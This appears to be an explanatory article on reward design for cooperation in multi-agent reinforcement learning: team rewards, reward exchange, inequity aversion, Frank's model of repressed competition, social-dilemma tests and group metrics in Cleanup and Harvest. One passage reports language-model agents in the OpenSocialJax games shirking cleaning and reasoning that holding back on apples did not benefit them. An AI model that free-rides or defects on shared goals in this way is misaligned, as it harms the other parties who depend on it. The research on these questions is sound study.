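# Shared team rewards and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning

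## Why separate learners compete, and how a changed reward can stop them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at the same time from the rewards they receive in a shared environment. If each program learns only from its own reward, the group often does badly. The learners may use up a shared resource, or none of them may do the work that they all depend on but that earns no reward. A designer can encourage cooperation by changing the rewards without changing the environment. The designer can give every learner the team's total reward, make each one give away part of its own, or subtract a penalty when one receives more or less than the others. This penalty is called inequity aversion, a term from economists' models of people who dislike unequal outcomes.

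### The learner and its reward

An agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy usually gives each available action a probability, and in recent work a neural network computes these probabilities. After acting, the agent receives a reward, which is a number, such as plus one for picking up an apple. Learning adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

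The agent learns to raise its return, the sum of its rewards over a whole run of play (an episode). Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number slightly below one. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used γ = 0.99 in episodes of 1,000 steps, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one five hundred steps away for less than 1 per cent. Damage that appears half an episode later therefore has almost no effect on whether the agent learns to take an apple within reach.

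A Markov game is the standard mathematical description of many agents in one world. In the version that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set out, the world is at each step in some state, of which every agent sees a part. All agents act, and their joint action fixes the odds of the next state as well as the reward of each agent. Agent *i* then tries to maximise the expected value of

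r<sub>i</sub>(0) + γ r<sub>i</sub>(1) + γ² r<sub>i</sub>(2) + …

where r<sub>i</sub>(t) is its own reward at step *t*. That reward depends on what everybody does, while agent *i* controls only its own part.

An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Each agent can therefore run a single-agent algorithm unchanged. But the environment changes as the other agents update their policies, and the learner's reward doesn't reflect how its actions help or harm them.

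Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained independent learners on a fruit-gathering game and a hunting game, and showed how conflict can emerge from competition over shared resources. They introduced the term sequential social dilemma for a game played over many steps in which selfish policies benefit the individual but leave the group worse off than cooperation would. Game theory predicts that self-interested agents sharing a stock such as a fishery or pasture will generally miss the outcomes that are good for the group. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, proposed observing what independent learners do by trial and error instead of relying on that prediction. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Cleanup, a game in which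 apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, agents with no social term in their reward ended up with a group total of about zero.

### A dilemma with two players

The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version from Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), each of two players either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds 1 to the player's own reward, while cooperating adds 3 to the other player's reward instead.

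| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Defecting earns a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, which makes it the dominant action. A learner can discover this without knowing the rules. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + 1, so a learner that tries both often enough will find that defecting earns more. The other learner finds the same, and both end up with 1 when each could have had 3, because each defection gains the defector 1 and reduces its partner's reward by 3.

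Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, ran a game of this type with 64 independent Q-learners, agents that keep a running estimate of what each action pays. Every agent played every other, and all of them defected when they learned only from their own payoffs. The set-up made cooperation difficult because the agents valued only the immediate payoff and, although they could tell their opponents apart, had no memory of what an opponent had done earlier. When players meet repeatedly and remember past actions, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. But Willis and colleagues point out that repetition adds good equilibria to a game without removing the bad ones, so learners can still settle into mutual defection.

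### Frank's model of repressed competition

Evolutionary biologists face a similar puzzle. A gene in a genome or a bee in a hive could gain by taking more than its share and harming the group, yet genes and bees still cooperate. The biologist Steven Frank proposed one answer, repression of competition, in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), and reviewed the idea and its history in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003). The term covers any arrangement that stops members of a group from gaining at each other's expense, so that they gain only when the group does.

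The model starts from a group without any such arrangement. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains it term by term. Each member has a competitiveness *z*, and the group's average is z̄. The member's fitness *w*, its success in leaving descendants, is

w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

The first factor is the member's share of the group's output, where 1 means an equal share. The second is the output itself, which falls as members put more effort into competing for it.

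In a group of five, all with *z* = 0.5, every share is 1 and output is 0.5, so each member's fitness is 0.5. If one member raises its *z* to 0.6, the average rises to 0.52 and output drops to 0.48. That member's share grows to about 1.15, so its fitness rises to 0.55, while the other four fall to 0.46. The group has lost, but the member that caused the loss has gained, so selection favours a higher *z*. Frank's equilibrium is *z* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is the relatedness of a member to its group, itself included. For five unrelated members, *r* is one fifth because each is a fifth of its own group, so competitiveness climbs to 0.8 and everyone's fitness falls to 0.2.

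Suppose instead that something forces an equal division. The first factor is now 1 for everybody, whatever anyone does, so fitness is 1 − z̄ and a member can gain only by raising output. The member that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 still lowers output to 0.48, but its own fitness now falls from 0.5 to 0.48 as well. If it moved to 0.4 instead, output would rise to 0.52, and it would gain along with the rest.

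Frank's plainest biological case is fair meiosis. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of a pair have equal chances of being included, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and each passes on more copies only if the animal has more offspring. Some chromosomes break this rule and get into more than half of the eggs or sperm. As they spread, they often carry harmful genes with them, a harm that fair meiosis normally prevents.

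In nature somebody has to enforce the equal division, and enforcement costs something. Frank therefore gives each member a second trait, *a*, its investment in policing the others. The version in the 2003 review is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā) z / z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā) z̄]

The first factor decreases with the member's own policing, at rate *c*, and with its own competing, at rate *d*. The middle factor is again the member's share of the takings. The group divides a fraction ā equally, where ā is its average policing, and the members compete for the rest. The last factor is output, which is now reduced only by the competition that policing fails to stop. When ā, *c* and *d* are all zero, the formula reduces to the simple one above.

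When competing has no cost of its own, policing can start in a group that has none if *r* < 1 − *c*, where *r* is relatedness and *c* is the cost of policing. Low relatedness therefore helps policing start. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so they gain little from policing, whereas unrelated individuals start out so badly off that a small improvement outweighs the cost. Artificial agents that learn separately from their own rewards resemble unrelated individuals in this respect.

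Two of Frank's results suggest caution in borrowing the idea. First, partial policing can increase competitiveness. If competing costs nothing and policing in the group of five stays at one half, the formula gives an equilibrium competitiveness of 1.33, up from 0.8, although output still improves from 0.2 to 0.33. Frank compares a heavily policed group to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless until it reaches the surface. Second, removing the profit from competition does not by itself make anyone productive. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, which shifts reproduction back to the queen, but nobody has shown that the workers whose eggs are eaten then work harder for the hive.

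### From fitness to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent's return corresponds to fitness in the model, and the collective return, the total reward all agents earn in an episode, corresponds to the group's output. Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma also split into a share and a total. Two cooperators each get half of 6. If one of them defects, the total falls to 4 but the defector takes all of it, so its payoff rises from 3 to 4. Against a defector, switching from cooperation to defection lowers the total from 4 to 2 but raises the player's share from nothing to half. In both cases, the larger share outweighs the smaller total. If the shares are fixed at one half, each player gets 3 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 1 when both defect, so cooperating becomes the dominant action.

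A designer has several ways to get this effect or something near it:

- Common reward gives every agent the same signal, the sum or average of all agents' rewards, so that nobody can enlarge its share.
- Reward exchange lets each agent keep a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, which equalises rewards in part and, when *s* is one divided by the number of agents, completely.
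- Inequity aversion leaves each agent its own reward and subtracts a penalty for earning less than others (often called envy), for earning more (often called guilt), or for both.

Inequity aversion fits Frank's model least well. Guilt reduces what an agent gains from taking a larger share, as fair division does. Envy is closer to a motive for policing, since an agent that has fallen behind can narrow the gap by lowering the others' rewards. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a way to do this, a beam for fining one another.

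Policing also places a burden on Frank's animals, and much of his mathematics is about when they will accept it. A designer who writes the new reward into the training program places no such burden on the agents, but does need to know what reward every agent received.

### The biological comparison in multi-agent research

Researchers who train groups of agents often compare their work with evolution, but they usually draw on different parts of the theory from Frank's. Rosseau and colleagues use kin selection, the principle that helping relatives can spread because relatives carry the same genes. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and added the other agents' payoffs to its reward, each weighted by the fraction of genes the two had in common. Cooperation appeared where that fraction exceeded the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is Hamilton's rule. In the Prisoner's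 Dilemma above, the cost is 1 and the benefit 3, so agents that share more than a third of their genes should cooperate. If two agents have identical genes, the weight is 1 and each is rewarded with the pair's total payoff. The weight therefore gives a scale from ordinary self-interest at 0 to common reward at 1. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts such a scale with the usual practice, where agents cooperate fully inside a team and not at all outside it.

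Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) come closest to Frank in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They discuss the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of many-celled animals, in which separate units became parts of a larger one and conflict among them had to be suppressed or channelled. They compare cooperative multi-agent learning to these transitions, describing it as an attempt to solve problems with collectives whose incentives agree, and they judge the attempts so far brittle and poor at coping with new situations. An earlier manifesto, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), likewise describes living things and institutions as units made of smaller interacting units. But neither Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues cite Frank. Calling a team reward "repression of competition" is an interpretation,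 and people who use team rewards mostly describe them in other terms.

### Learning from one number, selected by another

The analogy has a serious gap. In Frank's model, fitness is share times output, and it determines which members leave copies. A designer who changes a reward changes what an agent learns from, but people may use a different measure to choose which agents to keep or copy. Suppose two agents train on the pair's total, but their developer afterwards ranks agents by what each earned for itself. A cooperator that meets a defector earns 0 while the defector earns 4, so the defector ranks higher, and selection brings back the competition that the shared reward removed from learning.

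The designs differ in whether they change the agents' actual payoffs. Willis and colleagues intend reward exchange as a binding contract that transfers payoffs between agents, so an agent's final score changes along with its incentive. They contrast it with reward shaping, in which the designer adds a term to the agent's internal reward but leaves the payoffs unchanged. A self-interested party may have no reason to adopt such a term. Inequity aversion and a common reward used only during training are both reward shaping.

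Wang and colleagues trained agents on a reward that differed from the score used to select them. The agents learned from the game's reward plus the output of a small "reward network" that took in every player's recent or expected rewards, while a slower process of selection copied the more successful networks. When each agent had its own reward network, selected on that agent's own return, and met its partners at random, the networks tended to evolve selfishly, and the groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without one. When all five players in a game shared one reward network, selected on the group's total return, the groups matched the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, even though selection still copied the policies according to individual return. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from sharing the network and how much from selecting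 it on the group's return, because both changed at once. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that this is not a standard case of selection between groups, because the policies kept moving from one reward network to another.

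## Showing that a task is a social dilemma and choosing what to measure

A group of learners may do badly because they missed a policy that would have benefited all of them, rather than because their interests conflict. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. Eating a green one gives a reward of 2, split among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But each mushroom eaten makes more of its colour grow, and the new green ones reward everybody again when other agents eat them. Over a whole episode, even a selfish agent does better by eating green. Agents that trained in the full group from the start missed this because the benefit arrives many steps later, and they ate almost nothing but red. Agents that trained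 alone at first, and then in gradually larger groups, learned to eat green. Exchanging rewards did not improve their results further.

A designer's first job is therefore to show that individual and group interests really conflict in the task at hand.

### Cooperation as a property of policies

In a game with two players and two actions, four payoffs settle the matter. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when

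- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 has both greed and fear, since T exceeds R by 1 and P exceeds S by 1. Chicken has only greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator but does better cooperating with a defector than defecting too. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so a player defects only out of fear that the other will.

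In a game that lasts 1,000 steps, no single action amounts to cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues labelled whole policies as cooperating or defecting. The researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. The researcher then has the labelled policies play each other and averages their returns to fill in R, P, S and T. If these values meet the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that researchers therefore have to measure the dilemma rather than assume it.

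Leibo and colleagues first tested Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples worth 1 each and can remove a rival for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself. They trained independent learners for 40 million steps while varying how quickly apples returned and how long a removed player stayed away. The agents used the beam often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and seldom when apples were plentiful. The researchers then used the aggressive policies as defectors and the peaceful ones as cooperators. Most of the settings that passed the test for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent could take all the apples, and an agent that never fired back never had the apples to itself.

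In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each receives a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. Depending on the size of this bonus and how close the wolves had to be, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken or a Stag Hunt. Even when the two games had the same kind of payoff table, agents learned to behave differently in them. A larger neural network led to more defection in Gathering, where defecting requires the difficult skill of aiming the beam, but to less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together. A payoff table can show a conflict of interest, but not how hard each behaviour is to learn. In both games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily.

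### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

With more than two agents, a payoff table needs one dimension per agent and soon becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It assumes that the agents are interchangeable, so that an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. Call that number *x*, which runs from 0 to N − 1 in a group of N. C(*x*) is what the agent earns on average by cooperating, and D(*x*) what it earns by defecting. The game is an N-player sequential social dilemma when

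1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating with everyone beats cooperating alone
3. D(*x*) > C(*x*) when *x* is small (fear), or when *x* is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues write R<sub>c</sub>(ℓ) and R<sub>d</sub>(ℓ) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a group with ℓ cooperators. C(*x*) is therefore R<sub>c</sub>(*x* + 1), because an agent that cooperates adds one to the count, and D(*x*) is R<sub>d</sub>(*x*). Their diagrams include this shift, but their printed conditions for fear and greed omit it.

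Suppose five agents depend on one water supply. Each can help keep it clean by giving up 3 apples. If nobody helps, nobody gathers anything. With one, two, three, four or five helpers, every agent gathers 1, 5, 9, 10 or 11 apples, respectively.

| Others who help (*x*) | Payoff for helping, C(*x*) | Payoff for not helping, D(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 5 |
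| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 10 |

The diagram plots the last two columns as curves over *x*. The C curve ends at 8, above the start of the D curve at 0 and above its own start at −2, so the first two conditions hold. The D curve is above the C curve at the left edge, which indicates fear, and at the right edge, which indicates greed. In the middle, the C curve is higher, so an agent gets more reward by helping.

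The curves also show the Nash equilibria, where no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If nobody helps, a lone volunteer would fall from 0 to −2, so nobody starts. If three help, each helper earns 6 and would get 5 by stopping, while each of the other two earns 9 and would get 7 by helping. Those two are free riders, agents that do little because they benefit from others' work anyway. The group's total is 0 with no helpers, 36 with three and 40 with five. Selfish learners could get stuck with no helpers or settle at three, but they have no reason to stay at five.

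Other researchers define social dilemmas differently. Willis and colleagues require that an agent's switch to cooperation raises the group's total whatever the others do, that each agent gains by defecting in at least one situation, and that all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The water supply meets this definition, since its total rises with every helper, but Externality Mushrooms does not, because its total was highest with one defector. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) counts a game as a dilemma when its price of anarchy exceeds 1. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 6 divided by 2, or 3. This measure is a single number, but computing it requires the equilibria, which nobody can list for a large game played over many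 steps.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Most experiments on changed rewards use Cleanup, Harvest or both, which are grid games that Hughes and colleagues set up for five agents. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an agent must give up some of its own reward to provide something that everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each agent has a personal incentive to use up something that everyone shares.

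In Cleanup, an agent earns 1 for each apple it eats. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and at 40 per cent they stop. Every episode begins just beyond that point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning pays nothing, and the river is some way from the orchard, so a cleaner misses apples that the others eat. (The supplement gives the growth probability as 0.125*x*, with *x* the saturation of the river, which would make apples grow faster in dirtier water. Anyone rebuilding the game should follow the main text, where waste slows growth.)

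In Harvest, apples are again worth 1, and no one has to clean. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch immediately gets a reward of 1, but no more apples grow there for anyone until the next episode.

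In both games, agents can also fine one another with a beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from its target's, while a miss doesn't change either reward. Each hit therefore cancels out the reward from 51 apples in the group's total, which is a reason to count apples eaten separately from reward, as Hughes and colleagues did in Harvest.

Later versions keep the same names but use different settings, so raw scores from different versions are not comparable. Willis and colleagues used seven agents and 2,000 steps. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster benchmark, sets the regrowth probabilities at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.025, so a spot with a single neighbour takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow.

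### Making some agents cooperate and others defect

Drawing the diagram for a game like this requires agents that reliably cooperate or reliably defect. Hughes and colleagues got them by altering the environment. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and added a small group reward to encourage the rest to clean. They trained agents with these changes, plotted average returns against the number of cooperators, and found that both games met the conditions for a social dilemma.

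Willis and colleagues selected policies by how they had been rewarded in training, without changing the rules of the games. Defectors had learned only from their own rewards, and cooperators from rewards partly exchanged with the other agents. They ran every mixture of the two for 225 episodes. In Harvest, an agent earned more by defecting no matter how many others cooperated, while each additional cooperator raised the group's total reward. Cleanup also qualified as a social dilemma. Its total reward jumped between one and two cooperators because a single agent cannot clean fast enough to reduce the waste.

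Guo and colleagues used cooperators trained on the team's total reward and got a different result for Harvest. They found fear but no greed, since an agent did better by cooperating when all the others cooperated. The two groups used different versions of the game and different policies, so both results can be right. A Schelling diagram depends on the chosen policies as well as the game, and a policy that wasn't chosen might outperform them. A designer who relies on such a diagram should say how the cooperators and defectors were produced, and preferably try more than one way of producing them.

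A simpler check is to vary the number of agents. In the Harvest experiments of Willis and colleagues, a single agent collected more than any group did. Groups of two to four did well in all five training runs, but the total collapsed with five to seven agents. Since one agent could learn to look after the apples, the collapse came from having more agents. The cause could still be poor coordination rather than conflicting interests, so the diagram is still necessary.

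### What selfish learners did in a shared orchard

Perolat and colleagues had tracked how such a failure develops. They trained 12 independent learners in the predecessor of Harvest, where the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps instead of fining it. A single agent on a smaller map had learned a policy close to the best sustainable one. The group of 12 went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were still clumsy and apples remained plentiful. The agents learned to head for the densest patches and stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard by about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had moved at random. The total recovered from about episode 1,500 and ended slightly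 above its original level.

The recovery came from agents removing their rivals, not from restraint. They learned to do this when apples were scarce, because it left more for themselves, and gradually began doing it when apples were abundant too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) accordingly describes sustainability in Harvest as the result of excluding competitors. In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, which used up most of the apples elsewhere on the map. On maps with walled regions that were easy to defend, the agents' returns became more unequal.

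Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for agents that used the beam and agents that did not. Late in training, an agent always got a higher return by using the beam, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. However, the average return was highest with seven peaceful agents in the group and lower with eight. The game therefore fails the stricter test of Willis and colleagues if cooperating means not using the beam, but passes if it means leaving apples to regrow.

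*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in Harvest, but without the recovery. The collective reward of selfish learners climbed quickly to a peak and then settled well below it. An evaluator who stopped training at the peak would have concluded there was no problem.

### What to measure

The learners in the orchard became more skilful while earning less, and no single agent's return showed how the group was doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed measures of the whole group, which researchers still use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, applies them to policies that a language model writes. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also reports the last two measures below. R<sub>i</sub> is the return of agent *i*, and N is the number of agents.

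- **Collective return** is the sum of all R<sub>i</sub>. Perolat and colleagues divide it by the number of steps and call it efficiency.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, an economists' measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| / (2N Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub>).
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady eating gives about 500, and eating everything in the first 200 steps gives about 100.
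- **Lowest individual return** is the smallest R<sub>i</sub>.
- **Nash welfare** is a geometric mean of the returns. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return so that a zero does not wipe out the result, multiply the N numbers together, take the N-th root and subtract 1. (They count negative returns as zero, and in a game where costs can push returns below zero they first add 5 to each.)

Perolat and colleagues also proposed a measure called peace. It counts how many agents are in play rather than removed by the beam, so it applies only to games with a beam that removes agents.

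Suppose each of two five-agent groups collects 1,500 apples in Cleanup. In the first, the agents share the cleaning and eat 300 apples each. In the second, three agents eat 500 each, while the other two only clean and eat none. Collective return is the same, but Nash welfare differs. In the first group, it is 301 − 1 = 300. In the second, adding 1 to each return and multiplying gives 501 × 501 × 501 × 1 × 1. The fifth root is about 42, so Nash welfare is about 41. The lowest return is also lower in the second group, at 0 rather than 300, as is equality, at 0.6 rather than 1.

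Mohamed and colleagues found a gap of this kind between trained groups. One group collected 1,530 apples, about 300 per agent, but two agents did nearly all the cleaning, and its Nash welfare was only 70. Another group shared the work and had a Nash welfare of 270, though its collective return was about 12 per cent lower. The best method also depended on the measure. Among their Cleanup training settings, a learner that could see the others' true rewards had the highest collective return, while one that had to estimate those rewards had the highest Nash welfare.

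Each measure can also mislead. Equality is undefined when the total reward is zero, as it is for selfish agents in Cleanup that never clean, and heavy fines can push it outside its normal range. It also can't distinguish between methods when they all score high, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* found in Harvest. Sustainability ignores quantity, so a group that eats one apple at step 900 scores 900. Nash welfare is very sensitive to small changes in rewards near zero. If the two cleaners in the example ate 10 apples each and the total stayed at 1,500, Nash welfare would rise from 41 to about 107, while equality would rise only from 0.60 to 0.61.

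The averaging period also matters. If agents take turns cleaning from one episode to the next, each episode looks unequal even though the arrangement is fair. Mohamed and colleagues therefore average each agent's return over the last 20,000 steps of training in Cleanup and Harvest before computing any other metrics, which distinguishes groups that take turns from groups with fixed roles.

Returns do not show how a group earned them, so researchers also count behaviours, such as waste cleared or apples left unpicked. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenSocialJax* for eight recent language models. Each model played variants of both games in teams of five copies, with five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They recorded how evenly each team shared the cleaning and at which step it ate the last apple in the orchard. In the cleaning game, nearly every team left the work to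 fewer agents as the trials went on. In the harvesting game, no team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer than the other models did because they worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. From the third trial on, however, almost all of these copies noted that holding back did not benefit them, since the others would take the apples anyway.

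## Paying every agent the team's total

An agent that leaves an apple so that the patch can regrow often loses that apple to another agent. The most direct way to make restraint worthwhile is to reward every agent for each apple that any of them eats. Under this common reward, an agent that strips a patch loses the reward from all the apples that would have grown there.

### From separate rewards to one objective

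The environment still produces a reward r<sub>i</sub> for each agent at every step. The training program adds these rewards up and gives every agent the sum:

R(t) = r<sub>1</sub>(t) + r<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + r<sub>N</sub>(t)

Each agent now learns to maximise the expected value of R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …, which is the same for all of them. A change of policy that raises one agent's return raises everyone's by the same amount, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Some designers give each agent the team's average reward instead of the total. Dividing by N doesn't change which policies are best, but it makes the rewards smaller, so designers may have to adjust the learning algorithm's settings.

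In the water-supply example from the previous section, each helper gives up 3 apples, and all five agents gather more as the number of helpers grows.

| Agents already helping | Group total | Change if one more helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | +17 |
| 2 | 19 | +17 |
| 3 | 36 | +2 |
| 4 | 38 | +2 |
| 5 | 40 | – |

A selfish agent would not become the fourth helper, but its help would give each of the other four agents one more apple and raise the total by 2. Another helper always raises the total, so under a common reward helping is the dominant action, and the only equilibrium is for all five agents to help.

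### Coordination, exploration and the division of work

Agents with the same objective can still fail to reach it. Suppose two agents have to lift a crate together. If both lift, each receives 10. If only one lifts, the crate falls and each receives −5. If neither lifts, each receives 0. When the other agent lifts with probability *p*, the average reward is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) for lifting and −5*p* for waiting, so lifting is better only if *p* is above one quarter. Early in training, when each agent might lift one time in ten, the average reward is −3.5 for lifting and −0.5 for waiting, so both agents learn to wait.

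*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure called relative overgeneralisation, which arises when several agents must act together and the team loses reward if only some of them do. The paper also points out that an independent learner cannot always tell a random event in the environment from a teammate trying something new. A common reward doesn't help with either problem, because the other agents are still changing while each one learns.

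A shared team reward also doesn't help agents discover a reward that nobody has yet earned. In the version of Cleanup in SocialJax, the benchmark suite by Guo and colleagues, at least three of the seven agents must clean before apples will grow. An agent that cleans alone gets the same total as if it had stayed in the orchard.

A common reward also does not determine who does the unpleasant work. The previous section compared two groups that each collected 1,500 apples in Cleanup. One group shared the cleaning, and the other left it to two agents that ate nothing. Both groups receive the same common reward. The cleaners have no reason to stop, since they are rewarded for the apples that others eat, but the agents also have no reason to take turns. Fixed roles may even increase the common reward, because walking between the river and the orchard takes time. If the designer uses the common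 reward only for training, the two cleaners still score zero in the game itself.

Finally, because the team's total depends on every agent's actions, it is hard for an agent to tell what its own actions contributed, and some agents learn to do very little. The next section covers this problem.

### Common and individual reward in nine games

Guo and colleagues trained the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on both kinds of reward in nine games. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how much one update can change the policy. With the usual setting of 0.2, it stops pushing an action's probability up once that probability has risen by a fifth. In the independent form, IPPO, each agent chooses actions and estimates future reward using only its own observations.

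The table gives the average return of the whole group.

| Game | The selfish choice | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Take the other agent's coins, which gives the taker 1 and costs the owner 2 | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Take the last apples in a patch | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, with apples in two rooms that have one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, with two entrances to each room | 69 | 342 |
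| Clean Up | Leave the cleaning to others | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mine iron alone for 1, when two to four agents could mine gold for 8 each | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, and leave the blue ones, worth 3 to the others | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Use up tokens that would triple in number as a gift | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect tokens that count as defection | 144 | 227 |

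The common reward produced a higher total than individual reward in all nine games. The gap was smallest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where results under individual reward varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 40). The common reward multiplied the total by about six in Harvest: Open but by only 1.6 in Coop Mining, probably because mining gold already earns each miner a high reward and selfish agents did some of it.

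In Gift Refinement, a token is worth 1 to the agent that uses it, but giving it away turns it into three, and the receiver can triple those again by passing them on. Agents with individual rewards gave away almost nothing and so missed most of this gain. Agents with a common reward earned nearly five times as much. If both groups picked up about the same number of tokens, each token picked up by the common-reward agents must have been worth nearly 5 on average. Because a token passed on once becomes only three, they must have passed many of them on twice.

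A common reward was not always best. In Clean Up in particular, agents that shared only part of their rewards collected considerably more than 970.

Guo and colleagues also tested multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), one of two methods that use information about the whole team during training. MAPPO estimates future reward from the observations of all agents, although each agent still acts on its own observations. In Clean Up, its agents cleaned about 134 river tiles, compared with 110 for IPPO with a common reward and 9 for IPPO with individual rewards. But it learned less steadily, and it did worse than IPPO with a common reward in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement. Guo and colleagues credit the central estimate with encouraging cooperation, but their settings for MAPPO in Clean Up also switch on a shared reward, which, unlike the estimate, changes what an agent earns.

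The other method, value decomposition networks (VDN), predicts the team's future reward as a sum of one term per agent, and each agent picks the action that maximizes its own term. VDN beat individual rewards in six games, but not in Clean Up, Coop Mining or Gift Refinement. In Clean Up, its agents cleaned only about 14 tiles. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sum, which cannot represent how the value of one agent's action depends on the actions of others. Cleaning, for example, achieves little unless two other agents are also cleaning.

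### The case against a group reward

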